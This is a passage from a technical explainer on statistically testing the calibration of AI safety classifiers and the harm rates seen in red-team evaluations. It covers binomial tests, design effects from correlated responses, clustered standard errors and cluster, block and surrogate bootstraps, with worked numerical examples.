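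Logarithmic axes show relative error on the diagram, as the ratio does in the table. The diagonal remains a straight line, and an error by a factor of two is the same distance from it at 0.001 as at 0.1. A bin with no harmful items has an observed rate of zero, which a logarithmic axis can't show, so the evaluator can mark the bin's upper bound with a downward arrow. *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams* proposes plotting the diagram on probability paper instead, to make it easier to judge the points quantitatively and compare them.

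*TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) replaces the average gap with test-based calibration error, the percentage of predictions that fail a binomial test. The method sorts items into bins and tests whether each prediction is compatible with the number of positive outcomes in its bin, usually at the 5% level. The score always runs from 0 to 100.

They trained a model on simulated data and then changed how common the outcome was in the test set:

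| Prevalence in training and test data | ECE | Test-based calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.0138 | 7.3% |
| 50% and 60% | 0.1097 | 98.8% |
| 1% and 1% | 0.0017 | 3.4% |
| 1% and 2% | 0.0139 | 92.3% |

The well-calibrated model in the first row does no better on ECE than the model with twice as many positive outcomes as it was trained to predict. The test-based score clearly separates them.

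That comparison used 6,000 test items, about 120 of them positive in the last row. With few harmful items, the binomial test rarely rejects anything. In the bin of 2,000 items with a predicted probability of 0.001, the score would be zero for any number of harmful items from 0 to 5. A low score can therefore mean good calibration or too little data. With a large enough test set, even a trivial error would push the score towards 100%.

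The score also depends on the bins. Suppose one bin combines the 1,200 responses at 0.01 with the 700 at 0.05. If both groups are perfectly calibrated, the bin's harm rate is about 2.5%, so the test rejects every prediction in it. An evaluator should keep the bins narrow in relative terms and report the ratios alongside the score.

### What a clean red-team result rules out

Safety testers often report that a model produced no harmful responses to a set of attack prompts. Kaur calculates how often this would happen by chance, which is $(1-p)^n$ for a true harm rate $p$ and $n$ independent prompts:

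| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first size is that of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and the second is that of the largest of the eight test suites in the analysis. If a model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench, that is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would also produce none more than half the time.

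Kaur also works out how many prompts different claims need. Under one standard, there must be enough prompts that a model with the stated harm rate would produce no harmful responses less than 5% of the time. Under the others, there must be enough that a result with no harmful responses would shift the odds by a required amount from the stated rate towards half that rate.

| Claim supported by a clean result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
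|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance of passing at the stated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last row would suit a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If a tester can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't shift the odds by even a factor of two when the stated rate is below about 0.0014%.

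Kaur concludes that for rare harms, testers should look for procedures that better separate safe models from unsafe ones, instead of adding prompts. In an illustrative calculation, one failure of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Such a campaign helps testers judge whether a model is safe, but it is less useful for checking a classifier's probabilities because it changes the population of texts.

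These results bound a model's harm rate and do not test calibration, since they involve no predicted probabilities. If a classifier has also scored the responses, however, a clean result can say something about its predictions. For independent responses with predicted probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of no harm under a calibrated classifier is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) \approx e^{-\sum p_i}$$

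when the probabilities are small. This is below 5% once the predictions add up to more than about 3, which is the rule of three in another form. If none of the running example's 8,000 responses at 0.001 were harmful, the classifier would almost certainly be overstating the risk there, because a calibrated one would produce that result only about 0.03% of the time. But a clean result can never show that a classifier understates harm, which is usually the more dangerous error.

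## What happens to the bands when outcomes are correlated across prompts?

The bands so far assume that responses are independent, so they are too narrow when responses to the same prompt tend to turn out alike. The size of the error depends on how strong the correlation is and how many responses each prompt has. Suppose, as before, that the 700 responses scored 0.05 are 20 responses to each of 35 prompts, and that the evaluator uses the 90% band for independent responses, which runs from 26 to 45 harmful responses.

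### The design effect

Write $r_i = y_i - p_i$ for a response's residual, its outcome minus its prediction. The mean residual in a bin, $\bar r$, is the height of the dot above the diagonal. For $n$ responses, its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\operatorname{Var}(r_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, r_j)$$

If the classifier is calibrated and every prediction in the bin is $p$, the sum of variances contributes $p(1-p)/n$, the usual binomial term. Consistency resampling reproduces only this term because it draws each outcome independently, which makes the covariances zero.

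The other sum runs over pairs of different responses. Assume that responses to different prompts are unrelated and that any two responses to the same prompt have covariance $\rho\,p(1-p)$, where $\rho$ is the intra-cluster correlation. If each prompt has $m$ responses in the bin, every response has $m-1$ partners, and the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

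The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size.

With 20 responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 700 responses carry as much information as 241 independent ones. The standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2.9} \approx 1.70$, which puts the ends of a nominal 95% band only 1.15 standard deviations from the diagonal instead of 1.96. A normal variable falls within 1.15 standard deviations of its mean about 75% of the time, so about 25% of calibrated classifiers would fall outside the band, instead of 5%.

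The 50 harmful responses at 0.05 are much less surprising once we allow for the correlation. The 90% band would then run from roughly 19 to 51. With a calibrated classifier, we would see 50 or more harmful responses about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% if the responses were independent.

| Cluster members in the bin | Correlation | Design effect | Coverage of a nominal 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
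| 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 93% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 75% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 55% |
| 200 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 74% |

These coverage figures use a normal approximation, which is reliable only when the bin has a fair number of harmful responses. The last row applies to test sets built from templates. Each template in the running example has 200 responses, so a correlation of only 0.01 within templates can lower coverage as much as a correlation of 0.1 within prompts.

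The number $m$ counts only the cluster members in that bin. A classifier that reads just the prompt gives all 20 responses the same score, so they land in one bin. A classifier that reads finished responses may spread them across several bins. If 350 prompts each contribute two responses to the bin, the design effect at a correlation of 0.1 is only 1.1. But different bins then share prompts, so their dots can move up or down together.

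When clusters differ in size, setting $m$ to the average cluster size underestimates the design effect. The correct value is $m = \sum_c m_c^2 / n$, where $m_c$ is the number of responses from cluster $c$ in the bin and $n$ is the total number of responses in the bin. Suppose a bin has 700 responses, with 20 each from 20 prompts and one each from another 300. The average is 2.2 responses per prompt, which would give a design effect of 1.12 at a correlation of 0.1. The correct design effect is 2.09, because most of the responses come from the large clusters.

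Correlation doesn't bias the dots, since a calibrated classifier's mean residual is still zero on average. But it does inflate ECE. In the running example, a design effect of 2.9 in every group raises a calibrated classifier's average ECE from 0.0014 to about 0.0024.

### The correlation that the predictions leave behind

The $\rho$ in the formula is the correlation between residuals, which can be much smaller than the correlation between outcomes. Suppose half of all templates lead to harm 2% of the time and the other half 8% of the time. Outcomes within a template are correlated, because one harmful response makes it more likely that the template is one of the riskier ones. But if the classifier scores the two kinds of template 0.02 and 0.08, its scores already account for this difference, and the residuals in each bin are independent.

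Now suppose the classifier gives every response 0.05. It is too low on every risky template and too high on every safe one. The errors cancel overall, so it is still calibrated, but within a template they all lean the same way. Writing $q$ for a template's true harm rate, the residual correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)} = \frac{0.03^2}{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.019$$

If the 700 responses came from five such templates with 140 responses each, the design effect would be 3.6. The count would then fall between 26 and 45 in only about 62% of test sets, instead of the intended 90%.

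By the same formula, a correlation of 0.1 would arise among prompts scored 0.05 if about a third of them had a true risk of 14.5% and the rest had none. That spread is not extreme, given that Angell and colleagues found risks from 0.02% to 45% among rewrites of a single request.

The classifier can also cause residual correlation, as when Qwen3Guard gives inflated scores to harmless responses to unsafe prompts. A similar pattern occurs across hospitals. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) notes that patients in the same centre are correlated and that a model's calibration commonly differs between centres, so results from a single centre can mislead.

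### Calibrated experts who fail a calibration test

The same problem arises when researchers score human experts. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines a widely used method for weighting experts' judgements. Experts answer questions whose true answers the analyst already knows, usually by giving the values they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The calibration score is the P-value of a test of whether the true answers fall between these values as often as the expert's probabilities imply. The test assumes the answers are independent.

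One of the panels in the paper estimated the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. If violence surged worldwide that year, most of the answers would be higher than the experts expected. An expert whose probabilities were right for each question taken alone could then fail the test because of that one surge. Calleo shows that this can happen even to an ideal expert who knows how the quantities vary together and reports exact probabilities. Calibration concerns each prediction separately and does not require the outcomes to be independent.

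In Calleo's simulations, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% rejected 3–6% of calibrated experts when the answers were independent. Under the strongest dependence, it rejected 14% of them with 10 questions, 57% with 50 and 68% with 100. Adding questions made the test worse because it treated them all as independent, when 100 questions held only as much information as about 13 independent ones. The same problem affects a reliability diagram when an evaluator adds more responses to the same prompts, because the term $(m-1)\rho$ grows.

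Correcting the test for dependence makes it less able to detect bias. With 30 questions and independent answers, the test detected 54% of experts whose estimates were off by half a standard deviation. Under fairly strong dependence, a version corrected with the true correlations detected only 26% of them. The uncorrected test detected 58% under the same dependence, but it also rejected 28% of calibrated experts.

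Calleo also points out that a single set of answers can't fully distinguish an expert's bias from a surprise shared across the outcomes. An evaluator has the same problem when a bin comes from one template. The classifier may understate harm in general, or the template may happen to be unusually harmful, and sampling more responses from that template won't show which.

### The same prompts, or new ones

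Whether the band should account for the correlation depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a result from econometrics that whether researchers should adjust for clusters depends on how they drew the sample and assigned treatments, not on correlation alone.

An evaluator may care only about the 35 prompts in the test set. A developer who reruns a fixed suite on each new model version is often in this position. Repeating the test would then mean sampling new responses to the same prompts. Each prompt has its own fixed risk, and given that risk, its responses are independent draws. If those risks average $p$, the variance is

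$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,(1-\rho)$$

With a correlation of 0.1, this is 0.9 times the binomial variance. The ordinary band is slightly too wide.

If a claim is about prompts that users have yet to write, repeating the test would mean drawing new prompts, and the variance is 2.9 times the binomial variance. Miller's error bars are for this kind of claim.

The 50 harmful responses out of 700 therefore show that the classifier very probably understates the risk on these 35 prompts, but the excess could easily be chance if the claim is about prompts of this kind in general. The right level of clustering also depends on what the claim covers. The evaluator needs to cluster by prompt if the claim covers new prompts written from the same templates, and by template if it covers new templates as well.

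Extra responses to the same prompts help much less with a claim about new ones. For $k$ prompts with $m$ responses each, the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]$$

and only the last part shrinks as $m$ grows. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 20 to 100 responses for each of the 35 prompts reduces the variance by about a quarter, at a cost of 2,800 more responses. Adding 12 new prompts with 20 responses each does the same with 240. However many responses the evaluator samples, 35 prompts can't be worth more than 350 independent responses.

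Repeated responses are independent draws only if the model samples them. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so the responses are nearly copies. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one model at temperature zero produced only 80 distinct texts. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can turn variation within a question into variation between questions. In an example with true-or-false questions of evenly spread difficulty, lowering the temperature triples the variance that remains after unlimited resampling. It also changes the behaviour being tested, which matters if users will get sampled responses.

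### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator doesn't need to know $\rho$ in advance, because the covariances can be estimated from the data. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a tool from the social sciences:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, and $D_c$ is the sum of each question's score minus the average score, taken over the questions in cluster $c$. This sum is far from zero when the scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, but if the scores are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel.

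To test calibration, the evaluator can add up each prompt's residuals instead of these deviations. In the example with 50 harmful responses, the scores predict one for each of the 35 prompts, or 35 in total. If 34 prompts produced one each and the last produced 16, the last prompt's residuals add up to 15 and every other prompt's add up to zero. The standard error of the count is then 15, so the excess of 15 is one standard error. If instead 15 prompts had produced two each and the other 20 one each, the standard error would be $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, and the same excess would be nearly four standard errors.

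This estimate tends to be too small when there are few clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 clusters, and report that with 11 to 20, tests that should wrongly reject a true hypothesis only 5% of the time do so 8–12% of the time. The running example has 50 templates in all, and any one bin may contain far fewer.

### How strong is the correlation in practice?

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three evaluations. In DROP and RACE-H, several questions are about the same passage, and in MGSM, each maths problem appears in ten languages. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives the design effect:

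| Evaluation | Questions | Clusters | Clustered / ordinary standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) is a closer match to the running example, with 20 responses per prompt. It measured how often language models recommend a particular estate agent, car salesperson or insurance broker, by putting 120 prompts to four models five times each and recording whether each of the 2,400 responses named an individual. The intra-cluster correlation was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407. The design effect ranged across markets from 2.31 for Poland to 8.86 for the Baltic states.

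Correcting for clustering changed one of the study's conclusions. On nine matched pairs of prompts, the models named someone in 66 of 180 responses in English and 28 of 180 in the local language. The P-value for this difference is 0.000007 if the responses are treated as independent, but 0.074 after the correction.

Naming an estate agent is not a harmful outcome. Each cluster also mixes four models that behave quite differently, so the correlation within one model could well be higher. The figure is also for outcomes, not residuals. Models named someone in about a third of responses about estate agents or car salespeople but only 9% of those about insurance. With a predictor that used only these category averages, the correlation between residuals would be about 0.20, and a better predictor would reduce it further.

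Correlations can be far higher when a model's answers barely change between runs. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three recent models imitated 340 survey respondents, answering two questions ten times for each. The correlations between runs were 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, high enough that ten runs give barely more information than one.

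Repeated ratings from a judge model are also correlated, which limits how much an evaluator gains by collecting several harm labels for the same item. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from each of a range of models and measured the correlation between ratings among items with the same true label, so that it reflected shared errors. On one benchmark, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, making ten ratings equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so even unlimited ratings from the least correlated model would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

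Some test sets have almost no clustering. On Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers to their own prompts, users rarely submit the same prompt twice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for correlation within prompts left the standard errors there practically unchanged (median ratio 1.000). A random sample of real traffic may be more like Arena's data than like a benchmark built from templates, unless many users copy the same jailbreak.

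None of these correlations comes from a safety classifier's residuals. They make 0.1 a plausible correlation for 20 responses to one prompt, but an evaluator would have to estimate it for each classifier and test set.

### What counts as one observation?

An evaluator needs to know whether the counts are of prompts or responses before choosing a band. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports 4 flagged prompts out of 328 but gives no total for harmful responses. Kaur calculates that if the prompt is the unit, the exact 95% interval for the share of flagged prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. That interval doesn't measure how often a user would receive a harmful response.

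The published details leave a wide range for the share of responses that were harmful. The testers flagged 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. About half of the five responses to one flagged prompt were bad, so it contributed two or three. If the testers flagged a prompt when at least one response was bad, the other three contributed between one and five each. The total could then be anywhere from 5 to 18, which is 0.3% to 1.1% of responses. If the true rate were 0.5% of responses, a classifier that predicted that rate exactly would seem to understate harm by more than half compared with the 1.2% of prompts flagged.

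Treating all 1,640 responses as independent would make the interval too narrow, because they consist of five responses to each of 328 prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoids this by using the prompt cluster as its unit of inference. Its main comparisons include 50 responses to each of eight standard questions. If responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.1, those 400 responses would give about as much information as 68 independent ones.

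For adaptive attacks, Kaur argues that the unit should be even larger. An expert who sends a hundred probes, basing each on the last reply, has run only one trial, and an independent repetition means starting again with a different operator or random seed. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the nine disclosures included the information about dependence needed to put a band around a harm rate.

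## Which bands allow for the correlation?

An evaluator who knows which responses belong together can build a confidence band with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts or templates instead of single responses. A consistency band is harder to correct, because the evaluator has to simulate correlated outcomes, and calibration doesn't determine how strongly they are correlated. The examples below assume that harm is common enough for a bin to contain dozens of harmful responses.

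### Redrawing whole clusters

For a test set with $k$ clusters, the cluster bootstrap works like this:

1. Draw $k$ clusters at random from the $k$ in the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. Keep every response in each drawn cluster, with its prediction and its label. If a cluster comes up twice, include all its responses twice.
3. Plot the reliability diagram for the new set, using the original bins.
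4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times.
5. In each bin, take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed rates as the ends of a 90% band.

Resampling keeps all responses to the same prompt together, which preserves their correlation, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how strong it is. It also preserves any correlation between bins that share prompts.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for language model evaluations with a function that resamples whole clusters, such as repeated responses to one question. The function is built for average scores, but an evaluator could give it the residuals in a bin and check whether the interval for their average includes zero.

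In the running example, 50 of the 700 responses scored 0.05 are harmful, and the 700 responses come from 35 prompts. The cluster bootstrap gives very different 90% bands depending on which prompts the harmful responses came from:

| Source of the 50 harmful responses | Resampling responses | Resampling prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 from one prompt, 1 from each of the other 34 | 5.6% to 8.7% | 5.0% to 11.4% |
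| 2 from each of 15 prompts, 1 from each of the other 20 | 5.6% to 8.7% | 6.4% to 7.9% |

When one prompt produced 16 harmful responses, about 36% of the resamples leave that prompt out, and each of those has a harm rate of exactly 5%. The band therefore includes the predicted 5%, and the evaluator can't reject calibration. When the harmful responses are spread across prompts, the band excludes 5%. It is also narrower than the band from resampling single responses, because the harmful responses are spread more evenly than independent draws would usually be. An evaluator who suspects that this evenness is luck can report the wider band.

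The ordinary bootstrap fails for isotonic regression when a classifier's output is continuous. This failure isn't fixed by the cluster bootstrap, which is safer with fixed bins or with a classifier that outputs only a limited number of values.

### Redrawing blocks of time and space

When correlation fades gradually instead of stopping at the edge of a cluster, forecasters resample blocks of neighbouring items, a method called a block bootstrap. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, used one to put 95% confidence bands on CORP diagrams for Australian thunderstorm forecasts. The forecasts gave the chance of lightning within 10 km of each point on a grid with points about 6 km apart, so a single strike could count at several neighbouring points.

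Their blocks covered both space and time. A block's length in each dimension was the square root of the data's length in that dimension, or about nine days for a 90-day summer. The bootstrap was circular, so a block that ran past the end of the data continued from the beginning. They found from 1,000 resamples that all three forecasting systems overstated the chance of thunderstorms across most of the range of forecast probabilities. They had also rounded the forecasts to whole percentages, which limits the problem with isotonic regression.

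A log of user traffic has a similar structure if a new jailbreak circulates for a few days and then disappears. The evaluator could resample runs of consecutive days, provided each run is longer than such an episode usually lasts.

### Few, unequal and crossed clusters

The cluster bootstrap treats the clusters in the test set as a stand-in for all possible clusters, which works poorly when the test set has only a few. Five clusters give only 126 different resamples, ignoring order, and running the bootstrap more times doesn't add any.

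The resulting bands are too narrow because, with $k$ clusters, the bootstrap's variance is on average only $(k-1)/k$ of the true variance, and the percentiles don't account for the uncertainty in that variance. If the clusters are equal in size and their harm rates are roughly normally distributed, a nominal 90% band covers the true rate about 78% of the time with five clusters, 85% with ten and 89% with 35. Under the same assumptions, the evaluator can correct this by multiplying the clustered standard error by $\sqrt{k/(k-1)}$ and using a $t$ distribution. For five clusters, the 90% interval then extends 2.13 standard errors each way instead of 1.64.

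Block bootstraps can have this problem too. Ninety days contain only about ten nine-day blocks, so if storms come and go together across the whole region, the thunderstorm bands are based on about ten independent pieces of evidence, however many grid points there are.

A large number of clusters doesn't help much if one of them is very big. Suppose one template supplies 350 of the 700 responses in a bin and 35 others supply 10 each. When most of the variation is between templates, a rough effective number of clusters is

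$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_c m_c^2}$$

where $m_c$ is the number of responses from cluster $c$ and $n$ is the total. Here it is 3.9, although there are 36 templates. About 36% of resamples leave out the large template and contain 360 responses instead of 700. It would be better to limit the number of responses per template when building the test set, or to report the large template separately.

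Clusters can also cross. In the running example, each of the 50 templates produces 10 prompts. If these cover the same 10 topics every time, responses about one topic may be correlated across templates. Redrawing templates keeps all 10 topics in every resample, so the band ignores the variation between topics. One solution is to calculate the clustered variance three times and combine the results:

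$$V = V_{\text{template}} + V_{\text{topic}} - V_{\text{template and topic}}$$

The last term treats each combination of template and topic as a cluster, which keeps pairs of responses that share both from being counted twice. This approach needs many templates and many topics, and ten topics is not many.

The evaluator also has to identify the clusters correctly. Suppose the 35 prompts come from five templates, with a residual correlation of 0.1 between responses to the same prompt and 0.05 between responses to different prompts from the same template. The true design effect is 8.9, but resampling prompts accounts for only about 2.9, so a nominal 90% band covers the true rate about 65% of the time. Resampling templates would be the right choice, but five is too few to do this reliably. The evaluator may also be unaware of some clusters, for example when several templates are based on the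 same published jailbreak.

### What calibration leaves open

Calibration determines how often responses with a given score are harmful, but not how often two of them are harmful together. If two responses each have a 5% probability of being harmful, the chance that both are harmful is 0.25% when they are independent and 5% when they always have the same outcome. Both cases are consistent with calibration, so the evaluator has to add a model of the dependence to simulate a consistency band.

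One option is to give each cluster a shared random effect without changing any response's own probability. In each simulated test set, the evaluator draws a standard normal number $u_c$ for every cluster and another, $e_i$, for every response. A response with prediction $p_i$ in cluster $c$ counts as harmful if

$$\sqrt{\lambda}\,u_c + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,e_i < \Phi^{-1}(p_i)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p_i$. The left side is always standard normal, so each response is harmful with probability exactly $p_i$. A low $u_c$ makes harm more likely throughout the cluster. The rest of the procedure is ordinary consistency resampling. Bowyer and colleagues use the same kind of construction to simulate two language models that tend to succeed or fail on the same questions.

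The parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, but it is not the correlation between outcomes. With $\lambda = 0.31$, that correlation depends heavily on the prediction:

| Predicted probability of both responses | Correlation between outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 |

Assuming a correlation of 0.1 at every prediction instead would give a much wider band at the low end. Without data on how the correlation varies, there is no obvious reason to prefer either assumption.

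Different bands are possible even with the same correlation. For the 700 responses scored 0.05, the shared normal effect gives a 90% band of about 20 to 52 harmful responses. Suppose instead that one prompt in ten gives the same outcome on all 20 tries, while responses to the others are independent. The correlation is still 0.1 and each response still has a 0.05 probability of being harmful, but the band is now about 23 to 55. The observed count of 50 is inside both bands, though it was outside the band for independent responses.

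The evaluator could estimate the correlation from the labels by multiplying the residuals of every pair of responses to the same prompt, averaging the products, and dividing by $p(1-p)$. This gives 0.28 when one prompt produced 16 of the 50 harmful responses. Without that prompt, the estimate would be slightly negative.

If the evaluator estimates the correlation, they can't compute the band before labelling anything. Estimating the correlation can also hide miscalibration. If the true rate were 10% on every prompt, the residuals would be too high on average, which would show up as an estimated correlation of about 0.05. This would widen the band, so the test could miss the miscalibration. Subtracting the bin's average residual from each residual before multiplying them avoids most of this problem.

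### Forecasts made in sequence

Weather forecasts come in a time order, which restricts how correlated the residuals of a calibrated forecaster can be. Suppose a forecaster issues each forecast after seeing all earlier outcomes, and each forecast is the correct probability given everything known at that point. Write $r_i$ for an earlier residual, $r_j$ for a later one, and $\mathcal{F}_j$ for what the forecaster knows when making the later forecast. Then

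$$E[r_i r_j] = E\big[r_i\,E[r_j \mid \mathcal{F}_j]\big] = 0$$

because $r_i$ is already known and the later residual is zero on average given that knowledge. The residuals are therefore uncorrelated even if the weather itself is strongly correlated from day to day. *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (2020) uses this property to test yes-or-no forecasts with running totals of their residuals.

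The argument is weaker for forecasts made further ahead. If forecasts are issued $T$ steps ahead, residuals less than $T$ steps apart can be correlated, because the forecaster hadn't yet seen the earlier outcome. Bröcker (2021), in *Testing the reliability of forecasting systems*, estimates only these nearby correlations and assumes that the others are zero, as calibration requires. For a single series of residuals, the variance estimate is

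$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\Big[r_k^2 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} r_k r_{k+j}\Big]$$

where the sums include only residuals within the series. Bröcker simulated correct forecasts of monthly rainfall, made four months ahead, in 1,000 series of 600 months. A test that ignored the correlations produced too many low P-values, so it would reject calibrated forecasts too often. With the estimated correlations, the P-values had the right distribution.

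*Assessing the Reliability of Ensemble Forecasting Systems Under Serial Dependence* (Bröcker, 2018) shows how much correcting for serial dependence can change the result of a calibration test. In one example, each forecast was a set of seven simulated outcomes, made ten steps ahead and calibrated by construction. The test checked whether the real outcome was equally likely to take any rank among the simulated ones. Over 100 time steps, the standard test gave a P-value of 0.0019, which would normally count as strong evidence of miscalibration, while the corrected test gave 0.72.

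A safety classifier doesn't satisfy the condition behind these tests, because it scores the twentieth response to a prompt without using the labels of the first nineteen. To be calibrated in this sense, it would have to raise its estimate when the earlier responses were labeled harmful. That is much stricter than requiring the right frequency of harm at each score, and few evaluators would want to require it of a safety classifier.

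### Surrogate series

Forecasts can be calibrated overall without making full use of what is known, and then even distant residuals may be correlated. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, illustrate this with nearly 1,000 hours of wind speeds at Horns Rev, an offshore wind farm in Denmark. They used the distribution of speeds over the whole period as the forecast for every hour. This forecast is calibrated by construction, but if the wind is unusually strong in one hour, it will probably be strong in the next hour too. The correlation remained clearly positive at lags of up to 24 hours.

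Their forecasts are for amounts rather than yes-or-no events. Each one gives a set of quantiles, such as the wind speed that the outcome should fall below 10% of the time. The reliability diagram plots how often outcomes actually fell below each quantile. To make consistency bars that allow for correlation over time, Pinson and colleagues generate artificial series, called surrogates:

1. For each hour, calculate the probability that the forecast gave to a value no higher than the one observed. Replace these probabilities, in rank order, with evenly spread values, then convert them to a standard normal scale.
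2. Estimate how much of the series' variation comes from slow fluctuations and how much from fast ones. This is the series' spectrum, and it contains the same information as its correlations over time.
3. Generate a new series with a similar spectrum but randomly shifted fluctuations. Its values are still standard normal, as calibration requires.
4. Count how often the new series falls below each quantile.
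5. Repeat the last two steps 1,000 times and take percentiles of the counts.

The first step removes any overall miscalibration before the correlation is estimated, much as subtracting the average residual does for clusters.

They tested the method on calibrated series of 400 time steps, using 1,000 series for each of two correlation patterns. In one, the correlation between neighbouring steps was 0.74 and faded steadily with distance. The other also had a 12-step cycle. The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% bars across 19 quantiles:

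| Correlation pattern | Bars assuming independence | Surrogate bars, estimated spectrum | Surrogate bars, true spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fading | 54% to 67% | 85% to 91% | 89% to 91% |
| Fading with a 12-step cycle | 45% to 60% | 83% to 91% | 89% to 92% |

The surrogate bars did much better, though they were somewhat too narrow when the estimated spectrum left out correlations at longer distances. The bars that assumed independence did least badly at the extreme quantiles. This fits the shared-effect model, where the same underlying dependence produces weaker correlation between rarer outcomes.

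Pinson and colleagues also applied the method to forecasts of wind power in western Denmark, made 42 hours ahead. The bars were widest in the test period with the most forecasts (800, compared with 600 in each of the other two), because its correlation was strongest. In another period, the forecasts looked miscalibrated, but every point was inside the bars.

An appendix proves that correlation widens the bars when the whole series shares one random success rate. The variance grows by a factor of the same kind as the design effect. The paper says this holds for any type of correlation, but the model used in the proof allows only positive correlation. Negative correlation, which occurs when harmful responses are spread unusually evenly across prompts, would narrow the bars.

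For yes-or-no forecasts, Pinson and colleagues suggest that it might be acceptable to assume independence, because the forecasts in any one bin may be spread sparsely over the period. For example, two rain forecasts of 30% could be weeks apart. They still advise checking for dependence before using ordinary consistency resampling. Their reasoning could apply to a random sample of user traffic, but not to a classifier that reads only the prompt, because it puts all 20 responses to a prompt in the same bin.

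The surrogate method needs items in a meaningful order, where the correlation between two items depends on the distance between them. Prompts built from templates have no such order, so a shared cluster effect is a more natural model.

### The average template and the next one

All these bands concern a classifier's average calibration over many clusters. A developer may also want to know how well its probabilities will hold up on one new template. Medical researchers have the same question when they take a model tested in several hospitals to another one, and *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* offers three ways to answer it:

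- **Grouping:** Sort each hospital's patients into groups by predicted risk, such as tenths, and combine the matching groups across hospitals.
- **Two-stage curves:** Fit a smooth calibration curve for each hospital, then average the curves at each predicted risk, giving more weight to the more precise ones.
- **A mixed model:** Fit one model to all the patients, with an average curve and a deviation for each hospital. Curves for hospitals with little data are pulled towards the average.

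All three methods produce a confidence interval for the curve of an average hospital and a prediction interval for the curve of a new one. On the log-odds scale, the usual 95% intervals in a large sample are

$$\hat\mu \pm 1.96\,\text{SE} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat\mu \pm 1.96\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\tau^2}$$

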